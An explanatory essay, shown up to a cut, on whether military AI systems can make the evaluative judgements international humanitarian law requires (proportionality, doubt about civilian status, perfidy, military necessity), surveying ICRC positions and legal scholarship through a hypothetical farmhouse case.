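# Whether military AI can make the value judgements required by international humanitarian law

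## Four rules of war that call for judgement

International humanitarian law (IHL), which many armed forces call the law of armed conflict, limits how people may fight once a war has begun. Whether the war itself was lawful is a separate question. Most of the written rules on attacks between states are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, but some older rules in the Hague Regulations of 1907 remain in force. To apply many of these rules, someone must make an evaluative judgement as well as find facts. An evaluative judgement applies a legal standard by weighing values, for example to decide whether civilian harm would be "excessive" or whether the war "imperatively" demands that a building be destroyed.

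Armed forces now use software to find and rank targets. They also have weapons that strike without further human action after launch, as described in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a machine can make evaluative judgements. Some hold that only people can. Others think machines can apply the rules, and a third group wants people to make the judgements beforehand and keep the machine within limits they set.

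In a hypothetical case, an infantry company is moving up a valley road when mortar rounds begin to land, apparently fired from behind a farmhouse. Drone video shows a man in work clothes walking from the house towards the firing position with something long over his shoulder. Villagers said that morning that a family was sheltering in the cellar. While the commander considers a strike, someone hangs a white sheet from an upper window and the firing stops. At another farm the day before, fighters hung out a sheet and then shot the soldiers who walked up to accept their surrender. Meanwhile, the company's engineers want to bulldoze a barn beside the road because it blocks the view of the next bend.

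### The rules and their sources

The man with the long object is a case of doubt. Article 50(1) of AP I requires an attacker who is in doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for things that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

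The rule of proportionality applies to the family in the cellar. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on attacks to refrain from launching such an attack, and to cancel or suspend one if it later becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

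The white sheet may be an honest surrender or a trick, and Article 37 prohibits some tricks. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to trust in a protection under the law of war, with the intent to betray that trust. The treaty's examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. Camouflage, decoys and false information remain lawful as ruses of war. Corn (2023) explains in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* that the rule exists partly because penalties for feigning a protected status give fighters a reason to keep themselves distinguishable from civilians.

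The barn is covered by Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations, which forbids destroying or seizing enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Schmitt notes in the *Virginia Journal of International Law* that few provisions of IHL refer to military necessity so directly, although he thinks the idea underlies all of IHL. Many other prohibitions have no such exception, and a commander who breaks one cannot plead necessity.

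Not every state with advanced military AI is a party to AP I. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Customary law binds states whether or not they join a treaty, and the United States accepts some of AP I's rules as customary law but disputes others.

### Who put these four together

Other rules of IHL also need judgement, such as the duty to take feasible precautions before an attack. This selection of four probably comes from Switzerland, though the source of the exact list is unconfirmed. Switzerland submitted papers on autonomous weapons in 2016 and 2017 at the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose member states decide by consensus. The index in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the later paper as *A "compliance-based" approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*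 (WP.9). According to foraus, a Swiss foreign-policy think tank, that paper insists that the development and use of these weapons must comply with existing international law.

*Laws for LAWS* (Acheson, 2016), a report on the April 2016 talks, quotes Switzerland's view that, given the robotics and AI of the day, it was difficult to conceive of an autonomous weapon that could reliably meet every obligation of IHL without any human control. Switzerland limited this claim to the technology of 2016 and to weapons under no human control, so with better machines it could in principle no longer hold.

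Neil Davison, an adviser in the ICRC's legal division, made a different argument a year later. In the UN disarmament office's collection *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (UNODA, 2017), he wrote that combatants hold the legal obligations and cannot transfer them to a machine or a computer program. No improvement in performance could refute that, because it concerns who owes the duty. Much of the later debate mixes the question of whether a machine can reach an acceptable answer with the question of whether a person must give it.

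### Finding facts, forecasting effects and applying the standard

Each of the four rules combines three tasks, which are establishing facts, forecasting and evaluating. A machine may be good at one of them and useless at another. Proportionality shows the division best. The commander first needs to know how many people are in the cellar, how thick its ceiling is and where the mortar stands. The commander then needs forecasts of how many of those people a given bomb would kill or injure, and what the company would gain if the mortar stopped firing. Suppose the staff estimate that the bomb would kill four civilians and that the company would clear the road an hour sooner. They must still evaluate whether four deaths would be excessive for that hour.

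| Rule | Finding facts | Forecasting effects | Applying the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about civilian status | What is the man carrying, and where did he come from? | What is he about to do? | Does enough doubt remain that the attacker must treat him as a civilian? |
| Excessive civilian harm | Who is in the house, and how strong is the cellar? | How many civilians would the strike harm, and what would it gain? | Is the expected harm excessive in relation to the expected gain? |
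| Perfidy | Who hung out the sheet, and what did they intend? | Will soldiers take the sheet as a claim to protection and expose themselves? | Does the act abuse trust in legal protection, or is it a lawful ruse? |
| Destruction of property | Who owns the barn, and what does it block? | How much safer would the road be without it? | Do the necessities of war imperatively demand its destruction? |

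The tasks differ in how people can check the results. Investigators can inspect the farmhouse afterwards to learn whether the long object was a mortar tube or a drainpipe. They can also compare a casualty forecast with the actual casualties, at least over many strikes. No later observation can settle whether four deaths were excessive. Two careful officers may accept the same figures and still disagree, and investigators can compare their answers only with other people's judgements. This matters because developers train and test machines against answers they already have. For the first two tasks, they can eventually get many of those answers from observation.

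The division is less clear in practice than in a table. "Civilian" and "military objective" are themselves legal categories, so a report that contains either term already includes some legal judgement. *Targeting People* (2019), by the British weapons policy group Article 36, argues, for example, that detecting a firearm would not be enough to classify its holder as a valid target, even when combined with data on the person's clothes, gestures, height and location.

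The first edition of the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives a harder case, in which a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he means to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in the hostilities and loses his protection for as long as he does so, but he keeps it if he means to sell the weapons for profit. His protection therefore depends on his purpose, a fact that no camera records. The example shows that some legal questions are hard for a machine because evidence is missing, even before any values have to be weighed, and a person watching the same video would lack the same evidence.

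Forecasts can also contain evaluations. To estimate the military advantage of silencing the mortar, a staff officer has to judge how much an hour on that road is worth, which depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. A figure for advantage that looks like a model's output may rest on priorities that somebody chose but did not write down.

### Bright-line rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish bright-line rules from open standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a bright-line rule, because the lawmaker has decided in advance what counts as too fast and a radar gun can show whether a driver broke it. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which leaves the driver, and perhaps later a judge, to work out what care required on a particular road in fog. Bright-line rules make the answer easy to predict but produce bad answers in cases their drafters did not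 foresee. Standards handle unusual cases better, but people disagree more about how to apply them.

IHL contains both bright-line rules and standards. A protocol to the CCW bans laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind unaided eyes, regardless of military advantage. The four rules in the farmhouse case mix the two types. Proportionality is almost entirely a standard. The presumption of civilian status has a fixed consequence, that the person must be treated as a civilian, but AP I doesn't specify how much doubt triggers it. The Hague rule is a flat ban with an exception whose scope is a matter of judgement. Perfidy comes closest to a bright-line rule because Article 37 defines its elements and gives examples, but someone still has to decide whether an unlisted trick is perfidy or a lawful ruse.

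Courts and militaries limit personal discretion by asking what a "reasonable commander" would have concluded, meaning a reasonably well-informed commander with the information available at the time. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes even this test as relatively subjective and finds that it leaves commanders and soldiers significant leeway. The damage from an attack is also not enough to judge its legality. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, points out that rockets which destroy civilian housing do not always amount to an indiscriminate attack, because the legal duties depend on the military objectives, the available information and resources, and conditions across the battlefield.

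Targeting software needs something more definite. GCSP explains that developers have to represent the rules as technical parameters, which means converting qualitative judgements into quantitative ones. Armed forces have made such conversions for human staff too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, borrows the Non-combatant Casualty Value from United States practice, a doctrinal concept that it uses to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. During an operation, a threshold makes a standard work like a bright-line rule. But somebody still had to weigh civilian lives against military gain to choose the figure, and they did so earlier, without this farmhouse in mind.

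### How the machines reach an output

"Military AI" covers several kinds of machine, and they differ in where an evaluation could enter.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors measure things such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight or electromagnetic signals. The weapon's mechanism or software compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description of what to strike, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. This does not require AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as simple autonomous weapons. It also includes some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit, and the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. The definition excludes weapons that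 only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

The person who activates such a weapon chooses a profile, an area and a length of time, but does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The matching process does not assess whether harm would be excessive. If the commander launches a loitering munition with a profile for mortars over the valley, the commander has to do any weighing before launch, and in the ICRC's view it has to cover every strike the weapon might make.

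Performance depends on four conditions that the ICRC sets out in its first edition. The profile must describe something that is a military objective, the sensor must detect the right features, the software or fuse must respond to them correctly, and the munition must hit what the system selected. The first condition is a legal question, and the other three are engineering questions.

Current practice avoids many of the hard cases. Militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the major exception. The ICRC also sees a trend towards a wider range of targets and places, which would make cases like the farmhouse more common.

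A trained classifier is a program that assigns labels, and it may sit inside an autonomous weapon or feed a display that people watch. Its developers collect examples with known labels, such as thousands of images that people have marked "mortar tube", "pipe" or "farm tool". During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, often many millions of them, so that its outputs agree more closely with those labels. On a new image, the classifier calculates a raw score z for each label, and a standard formula usually turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

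p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

If the raw scores for the object on the man's shoulder are 3 for "mortar tube", 1 for "pipe" and 0 for "farm tool", the formula gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The 0.84 is the confidence score, which may or may not behave like a probability. A classifier is well calibrated if about 84 per cent of the objects it scores at about 0.84 are labelled correctly. Developers can measure this only on test images, and the result may not hold for a different valley, season or enemy. If half of the training images showed mortars but only one in a thousand long objects in this district is a mortar, the score may be far too high. The formula's results also add up to one even when the object is something no label covers, such as a rolled carpet.

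Someone has to choose the score above which the system raises an alert or strikes. A lower threshold finds more mortars but also flags more drainpipes. Deciding how many drainpipes to accept for each mortar requires judging how bad each kind of mistake is, and the system cannot learn that from labelled pictures.

Decision support systems present information or proposals to people who then decide whether to attack. The ICRC deals with them separately from autonomous weapons. A typical system for proposing targets gathers drone video, intercepted signals and old reports, links records that seem to concern the same person or place, scores each candidate with classifiers or hand-written formulas, and ranks them. The commander might see the farmhouse as the third entry on a list, with a suggested weapon and an estimate of civilian casualties. The commander makes the final decision, but the designers'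 earlier choices about which data to include, how much weight to give each item and where to end the list affect which reasons for doubt the commander sees.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) found that states seem to agree that existing IHL does not prevent people from using autonomous functions to support, inform and implement "aspects" of the evaluative decisions that the law requires. SIPRI drew on states' contributions to the policy debate and an expert workshop that it held in November 2022. How much of a decision an "aspect" may cover is much less settled.

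Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, generate text. A developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment of a word in an enormous body of writing, then trains it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies and tasks with checkable results. To produce an answer, the model scores every fragment in its vocabulary and commonly applies the same formula to those scores as the classifier does. The program picks one fragment, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many current models generate lengthy working before the final answer. The same question can produce different answers on different runs, and rewording it can also change the answer. If a reply includes the phrase "80 per cent confident", that figure is also generated text and needs the same testing against outcomes as a classifier's score.

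The ICRC argues that nobody can reduce the contextual assessments in IHL to formulas or numerical values for a target profile. This objection fits the other systems well, but it is harder to apply to a language model because nobody has to write such formulas for it. The commander can describe the farmhouse, the cellar and the mortar in ordinary sentences, paste in Article 51(5)(b), and ask whether a strike would be excessive. The reply will use the rule's vocabulary and usually give reasons, but it is uncertain whether those reasons produced the answer. Any weighing happened in billions of trained numbers that no military lawyer could read through and approve.

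## The case that only people can make these judgements

Suppose the language model gives a good answer about the farmhouse, much like an experienced military lawyer's. Many lawyers and philosophers would still object, for different reasons, if the commander simply acted on it. Some hold that the law gives this task to people, however well a machine might do it. Others doubt that a machine can do it well, because nobody can turn the standards into a formula. Lieblich and Benvenisti, two law professors in Israel, argue that a state may not kill people under a program it fixed in advance. Some philosophers regard the decision to kill as a moral act that no machine can perform. People often treat these arguments as one, although each would prove something different.

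### Duties that fall on people

Article 57 of AP I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC cites this phrase and argues that, because states and armed groups are abstract entities, the law works only through the decisions of human beings. Human commanders and combatants must therefore determine whether the attacks they plan, order or carry out are lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. The ICRC also rejects the common description of autonomous weapons as deciding to attack. In its view, when a loitering munition dives on a truck, only the person who launched it decided to attack.

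The body of the ICRC's paper makes this argument in the same words in the October 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2026 edition adds an executive summary, which states more bluntly that determinations of lawfulness "cannot be delegated to machine processes".

Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and so about when a person has to make the determination. The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that starts when someone activates the weapon, because no person intervenes after that. If the attack began only when the sensor found a target, nobody would be making the required assessment when it was due, and it would be hard to see how any autonomous weapon could comply with the law. On the ICRC's reading, some can comply, provided a person has assessed every possible strike beforehand.

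The argument allows machines to assist. The ICRC accepts that they can carry out "certain technical tasks", but it leaves people to judge whether an attack is lawful, including whether the target is a military objective, and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on for that attack. If a commander is considering an attack on an old stone farmhouse, software may count the people who went down to the cellar and estimate the blast. The commander still has to decide whether the farmhouse is a lawful target and whether to trust a blast model built on data from concrete buildings. The commander also cannot use the machine's speed as an excuse. If a weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, the ICRC thinks the law may require a slower one that allows intervention, provided that using it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

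It is harder to settle how much of the legal judgement a person may adopt from a machine. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe brings together members of national parliaments, and its resolutions do not bind states. In *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and their necessary apprehension* (2023), it resolved that humans must "endorse" judgements such as the weighing of civilian casualties against military advantage, because these judgements are moral as well as legal. A commander who reads the model's reasoning, finds no fault and signs has endorsed the judgement without making it. The ICRC's verb is "determine", which seems to require that the commander could have reached the opposite answer.

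The tax office holds taxpayers responsible for their returns even when they use accounting software, but this does not imply that the software makes arithmetic errors. Similarly, the argument about duties establishes who is responsible for the strike on the farmhouse, and that this person must really have considered it. It gives no reason to think that the model's assessment is wrong, or that the commander would do better alone.

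Its supporters can accept this, because they are concerned about a commander having to answer for a decision that he or she did not understand. Many governments are also on their side. The CCW's group of governmental experts affirmed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to using these weapons lawfully. In 2022, 70 states told the UN General Assembly that people must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", though governments disagree about what is appropriate.

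### Standards that resist a formula

The ICRC's objection to formulas, which is worded the same way in both editions, concerns the content of the rules. The ICRC thinks even the basic labels "military objective" and "combatant" resist "being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". A civilian truck requisitioned by the enemy to carry soldiers is a military objective only while the enemy uses it for that. A hotel may become one while troops are staying there. To write a target profile that separated all such cases, a programmer would have to foresee circumstances that can vary endlessly.

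The Council of Europe's Assembly applies similar reasoning to proportionality. It holds that people base their judgement of whether an attack is proportionate on values and on their reading of the particular situation, "rather than on numbers or technical indicators". It says these decisions reflect ethical considerations and need human judgement, which it calls unique without arguing for the claim in its resolution. The Assembly concludes that a minimum of human control is indispensable.

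The Assembly is more optimistic than the ICRC about distinction, the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. It thinks a well-designed weapon could comply by striking only military targets. The two bodies' views are closer for some types of target. The ICRC accepts that a target profile can be very useful for tanks, military radars and warships, because their legal status changes much less than that of trucks and hotels. It thinks profiles are least useful for people, who may become protected within seconds.

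This argument combines two objections. The first is that a commander who launches a weapon at noon cannot know who will be in the target truck at three. The second is that nobody can write the legal test as a formula. Taken alone, the first is a reason to build a more capable machine, because a machine that examined the truck just before striking would have more information than the commander had at noon. Only the second counts against machine judgement as such.

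That complaint is much weaker against a system that learns from examples, as the language model did. Officers also learn what "excessive" means largely from cases and correction, and few could write down the rule they follow. A program might therefore be able to apply a standard that lawyers cannot state as a formula.

The ICRC's argument concerns control rather than judgement. It says that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing", and that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. It is most concerned about weapons whose functioning can change through machine learning after an attack has begun. It also doubts that a commander could use probability distributions to reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm.

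Together with the complaint about formulas, this leaves designers with a dilemma. A profile simple enough to explain will be too crude for the hard cases, but a trained system that can handle them may be too opaque to explain. The problem is serious for weapons and milder for decision support, where a person can reject a proposal if he or she has some ground for doubting it. The objection to trained systems would be weaker if engineers froze a model and showed how it behaved under conditions close to those of the operation. Commanders cannot see inside a lieutenant's head either, although they can question the lieutenant and hold him or her to account.

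The British group Article 36 would say that this reply concedes too much. Maya Brehm, who wrote its 2019 policy note, calls weapons that could one day assess proportionality an imaginary "techno-fix". In her view, people who propose such weapons confuse interpreting the law with computing a result.

One of Brehm's own examples suggests that the problem also arises when people make the decisions. In "signature strikes", drone crews attacked groups of men without knowing who they were, because their characteristics matched a pattern associated with terrorism. People took part before and during every strike. Critics objected that the categories did not match the legal definitions of who may be attacked, and that they weakened the protection of civilian men of "military age". If the critics are right, people were applying a crude formula, and their involvement did not correct its flaws.

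Schmitt argued, in a reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, that if autonomous weapons cannot meet the legal standards, customary law already makes them unlawful and no new treaty is necessary. Even if no machine could make these judgements, the argument would rule out only the uses that require them. A weapon that cannot weigh civilian harm might still be lawful on a stretch of open sea with no civilians in it, and the ICRC's proposed limits on where such weapons are used and what they target rely on that.

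### Discretion in each case

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, begin with administrative law, which governs how officials use power over individuals. An official who has discretion must exercise it by considering each case in light of the purpose of the power and the interests of the person affected. Officials may not commit themselves in advance to how they will decide. The rule is somewhat flexible. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, an English case that Lieblich cites, the House of Lords allowed a ministry to follow a general policy on grants so long as officials remained willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say.

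*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016), presented to the CCW's experts in Geneva, argues that this obligation should apply in war. Older law treated the enemy's population as part of the enemy. Under the Lieber Code, which the Union issued to its armies in 1863 during the American Civil War, enemy citizens were expected to suffer the hardships of war. Lieblich argued that most wars today set an advanced military against armed groups in places where no accountable government protects the inhabitants. In his view, the attacker there decides the fate of individuals, as a public authority does, and should owe them some of the same duties.

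Lieblich also appealed to equal moral worth. A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated data processing. He suggested that states that protect their own residents in this way cannot easily justify exposing foreigners to automated decisions about their lives.

He concedes that IHL does not refer directly to administrative law. The nearest text is the duty in Article 57 to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which he reads as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before pulling the trigger. He reads it this way because respect for people requires someone to consider their particular case, and because nobody can foresee a battlefield well enough to make good decisions about it in advance. He argues that an autonomous weapon lacks metacognition, the ability to examine one's own thinking,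 so whoever deploys it binds the state's discretion beforehand through the program. On this view, nobody would consider the man with the long object, because rules programmed before he left the house would determine whether the weapon attacked him.

Lieblich anticipated several objections:

- The programmers exercised discretion when they wrote the software. He answers that they did so at the wrong time, since the duty applies during the attack.
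- The commander exercised it at launch. He answers that commanders are unlikely to predict what the weapon will do and tend to over-rely on computers. If they could predict it exactly, the weapon would be too simple to satisfy IHL.
- A weapon could freeze when a situation becomes too complex. He answers that recognising complexity already takes discretion.

The last answer is only partly right. Engineers could set a weapon to hold fire whenever its sensors give conflicting readings or detect a person near the target, and neither rule requires much insight. Lieblich's point still holds for hard cases that trigger neither rule.

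Lieblich excuses bullets, rockets and artillery because the time between the human decision and the impact is negligible. That is true of a bullet, but a cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, long enough for a family to take shelter in the target building. A better ground for the distinction is that a person chose that particular building, even if the decision is out of date by the time the missile hits, whereas a person who sets a target profile chooses only a type of target.

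*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that a broad definition of autonomous weapons includes anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, along with certain anti-armour weapons and point-defence systems. Anyone who accepts Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument must either condemn these weapons or explain why a decision made in advance is acceptable when the target is a radar. Lieblich does accept the consequence for landmines, which he thinks may be indiscriminate precisely because they bind discretion in advance. He adds that a reasonable commander knows a mine is "dumb" and takes care with it, but may leave the judgement to a weapon that appears sophisticated. Researchers can test this prediction about commanders.

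Standing orders raise a similar difficulty. An order to fire on any vehicle that passes a barrier after dark settles many cases in advance, and a sentry who obeys it does not weigh each one. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described an order as a reason to set aside one's other reasons. Many legal systems reflect this by excusing a soldier who obeys an unlawful order, unless it was manifestly unlawful. If armies may limit a sentry's discretion in this way, it is unclear why they may not set similar limits on a weapon.

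A defender can answer that the order never binds the sentry completely. The duty of constant care continues, and the sentry can hold fire if they see that the vehicle is a school bus. The ICRC similarly holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because people must still cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Bassok (2016), in *Missing in Action*, argues that soldiers also contribute moral revulsion, which can lead them to refuse an unlawful order. He separates two tests for a manifestly unlawful order that courts tend to merge. One requires a soldier to refuse if an ordinary person would understand that the order is illegal, and the other if the order is morally repulsive. His example is the Israeli army's "Early Warning Procedure", in which soldiers asked a Palestinian resident to walk to a wanted neighbour's house and tell him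 to come out. Military lawyers and the attorney general approved it, and the army used it hundreds of times before Israel's Supreme Court ruled it illegal in 2005. Before that ruling, a soldier who reasoned about the law would have obeyed, but revulsion might have led him to refuse.

This suggests that machines may lack something closer to conscience than to administrative discretion. Bassok also warns that this human safeguard is weakening, because soldiers increasingly kill from a distance and rely on lawyers for clearance.

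Writing in 2016, Lieblich expected states to deploy autonomous weapons mainly against armed groups in failing states, where the comparison with government is most persuasive. But *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports wide use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine, both of which have governments of their own. Lieblich also tries to extend the duty to enemy soldiers. He argues that if the threat soldiers pose is part of what justifies killing them, someone must check that each soldier targeted still poses one. He acknowledges, however, that the traditional reading of the law lets an attacker target soldiers for their status alone.

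The other premise is that the machine runs on predetermined rules and cannot reflect. This describes a target profile well but fits a language model less well, since a language model can draft an answer about a case that no programmer foresaw, criticise the draft and change it. Whether that is metacognition or only resembles it is debatable. In any case, Lieblich's conclusion holds only as long as machines lack "true" discretion. His point about respect for the individual may not depend on that condition, but he would then need a separate reason why only a person can show such respect.

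### Moral judgement and the right reasons

Some philosophers argue that only people can make these judgements. Lieblich quotes Peter Asaro, who holds that due process includes the right to question whether a rule fits the circumstances and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are associated with the claims that moral judgement cannot be codified and that it must rest on the right reasons.

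According to the claim about codifiability, any list of moral rules will eventually meet a case where following it is wrong, and we cannot write a further rule that identifies when this has happened. "Never fire on a house that shows a white sheet" looked sound until the fighters at the other farm abused it. An exception for suspected tricks would fail when a frightened family hung out a sheet. This is a strong objection to a hand-written moral code. Against a trained system, it has the same weakness as the ICRC's point about formulas, because people learn much of what they know about fairness from cases, without a code, and a trained system might do the same. Defenders of the claim can reply that a system might match human answers and still fail to see why the family matters, but this reply relies on the claim about reasons.

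Two officers might both call off the strike on the farmhouse, one for the sake of the people in the cellar and the other to save the bomb for tomorrow. Most of us would think better of the first. On the view that only people can make these judgements, a machine is never like the first officer, whatever its output, because nothing in it cares about the family. Article 36's note describes several versions of this view. A demanding one requires whoever kills to understand what the act means. A milder one requires only that the system demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. A machine might conceivably do that, and tests could partly check whether it does.

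The demanding version is an ethical claim. Article 51(5)(b) compares expected harm with anticipated advantage and treats the two officers alike. Supporters could try to give the claim a legal basis through the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. The ICRC leaves both the clause and the ethical concerns out of its position paper, so its legal case does not depend on them.

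Lieblich also wants people to make the final decision, but sees two weaknesses in the ethical claim. First, people who make it must admit that they would prefer more deaths to fewer simply because a machine was involved in the smaller number. Second, they borrow ideas of dignity and due process from peacetime without explaining why these apply in war, where people killed by artillery shells aren't considered individually either.

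In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than people and better at following the law. Their objection is that IHL permits force against lawful targets but does not require it. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy can decide not to, whereas autonomous weapons would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to hold back as fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war.

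Engineers could program a weapon to spare some lawful targets, such as soldiers walking alone, but that would be a general policy, and nobody would be choosing to spare a particular man. A bigger problem for the argument is that soldiers ordered to attack often have little freedom to make that choice either. The argument is therefore strongest where commanders let soldiers hold back.

Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for a requirement of meaningful human control in the general principles of IHL, and more in human rights law. If their moral argument is right, it would hold however accurate machines became. They also ask how far the argument applies to decision support systems, where a person keeps the formal power to refuse the machine's recommendations but may defer to them too readily.

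## The case that machines can apply these rules

Lawyers who answer these objections also tend to make several claims without distinguishing between them. One is that IHL requires a lawful result, whatever kind of mind, if any, produces it. Another is that machines will comply with the law more reliably than soldiers who are frightened, exhausted or seeking revenge. A more modest claim is that many lawful attacks, such as shooting down an incoming missile, require few if any hard judgements.

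Each of these claims could be true without the others. Even if the law does not require the decision-maker to have a mind, perhaps no machine will ever produce lawful results in a village. If machines turned out to be more careful than soldiers, states could still require people to make the decision. And a gun that stops missiles may be lawful whether or not the law requires a mind, and whether or not machines are more careful than soldiers.

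### Reading the law for its results

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, finds no requirement in Article 57 that people judge whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC does find one, in the article's words "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and to hold back or call off an attack that would do excessive harm. In Jensen's view, each clause prescribes an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must carry it out. He accepts that the technology of 2020 had nothing like human judgement, but argues that the law would not bar a later machine that did the analysis as well as people do.

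Jensen cites state practice in support. Paul Ney, then the senior lawyer at the US Department of Defense, said in 2019 that human control is not an end in itself under existing treaties, and is at most a useful means of applying the rules that protect civilians. Greece and Germany told the CCW talks that year that the law does require some human control. Jensen infers from the disagreement that states have not accepted a binding requirement. This is a fair argument against a new customary rule, but it is much weaker against the ICRC, which claims to be interpreting words that states agreed to in 1977.

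Jensen also looks at how the negotiators understood those words. Several delegations disliked the phrase because it might put a heavy burden on junior officers, and Switzerland said it would apply the duty only to high command. Most wanted a single provision that also covered a junior officer in close combat. Jensen concludes that the duty applies throughout the chain of command, and even to the people who develop and approve a weapon, so somebody is always accountable for what an autonomous weapon does. This is a good reply to the worry that nobody would be. But the negotiators were arguing about which officers had the duty, so their debate doesn't settle whether an officer may hand the analysis to a machine, a question that hardly arose in the 1970s.

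He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot attacks a target in bad weather without seeing it clearly. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance, and does no legal analysis. Such attacks are routine, so the law can hardly require whoever releases the weapon to judge the target personally. However, a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed this target. Armed forces spread the judgement over several people, but an autonomous weapon might hit an object that none of them had considered.

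### Attacks that raise few hard judgements

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, expanded Schmitt's reply to the campaign group Human Rights Watch. They thought the critics had confused the lawfulness of a weapon with the lawfulness of using it. Some weapons, such as biological ones, are unlawful against any target. Others, such as the Scud missiles Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War, are unlawful only in some uses. Scuds were too inaccurate to reliably hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert.

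The same reasoning applies to the open sea. It would also allow a weapon that cannot tell a tank from a tractor to attack a tank formation in a remote desert. The user must be able to confine such a weapon to that area, and arguably to limit how long it operates, because few places stay empty of civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be unlawful from the start if it couldn't distinguish civilians from combatants.

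Writers in 2013 could say that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, starts from weapons already in use. These mainly have to recognise an object, because their usual targets leave little room for doubt. An incoming missile is hostile by definition, and little else afloat looks like a warship. Wood admits that there are exceptions, since an anti-radiation missile may home in on a civilian radar, and some anti-tank weapons, which detect engine noise or vibrations, may hit a bulldozer instead of a tank. Whoever launches such weapons has to know what else is in the area.

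Opponents can accept much of this, because little of it concerns machine judgement. A person judged that the desert was empty, and the use of the weapon depended on that being true. The sea is not always an easy case either. A warship's crew can surrender on the high seas, and in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacker.

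### Soldiers as they are

Schmitt and Thurnher read the Vincennes case differently, as an example of human error. The ship's computers correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. People also made the wrong decision in 1994, when American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

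Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he intends, and that no such soldier exists. He thinks the fair test is whether a weapon complies with the law at least as well as real soldiers do, and that machines will eventually pass it.

He argues in part that the task is easier than it sounds. Combatants in uniform are lawful targets whatever they are thinking. Those who want to surrender have to show it, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands, or at sea by lowering the flag. A machine therefore needs to recognise clothing and gestures, and seldom needs to work out what someone is thinking. But some cases, such as the ICRC's weapons thief, depend on a purpose that nobody can see.

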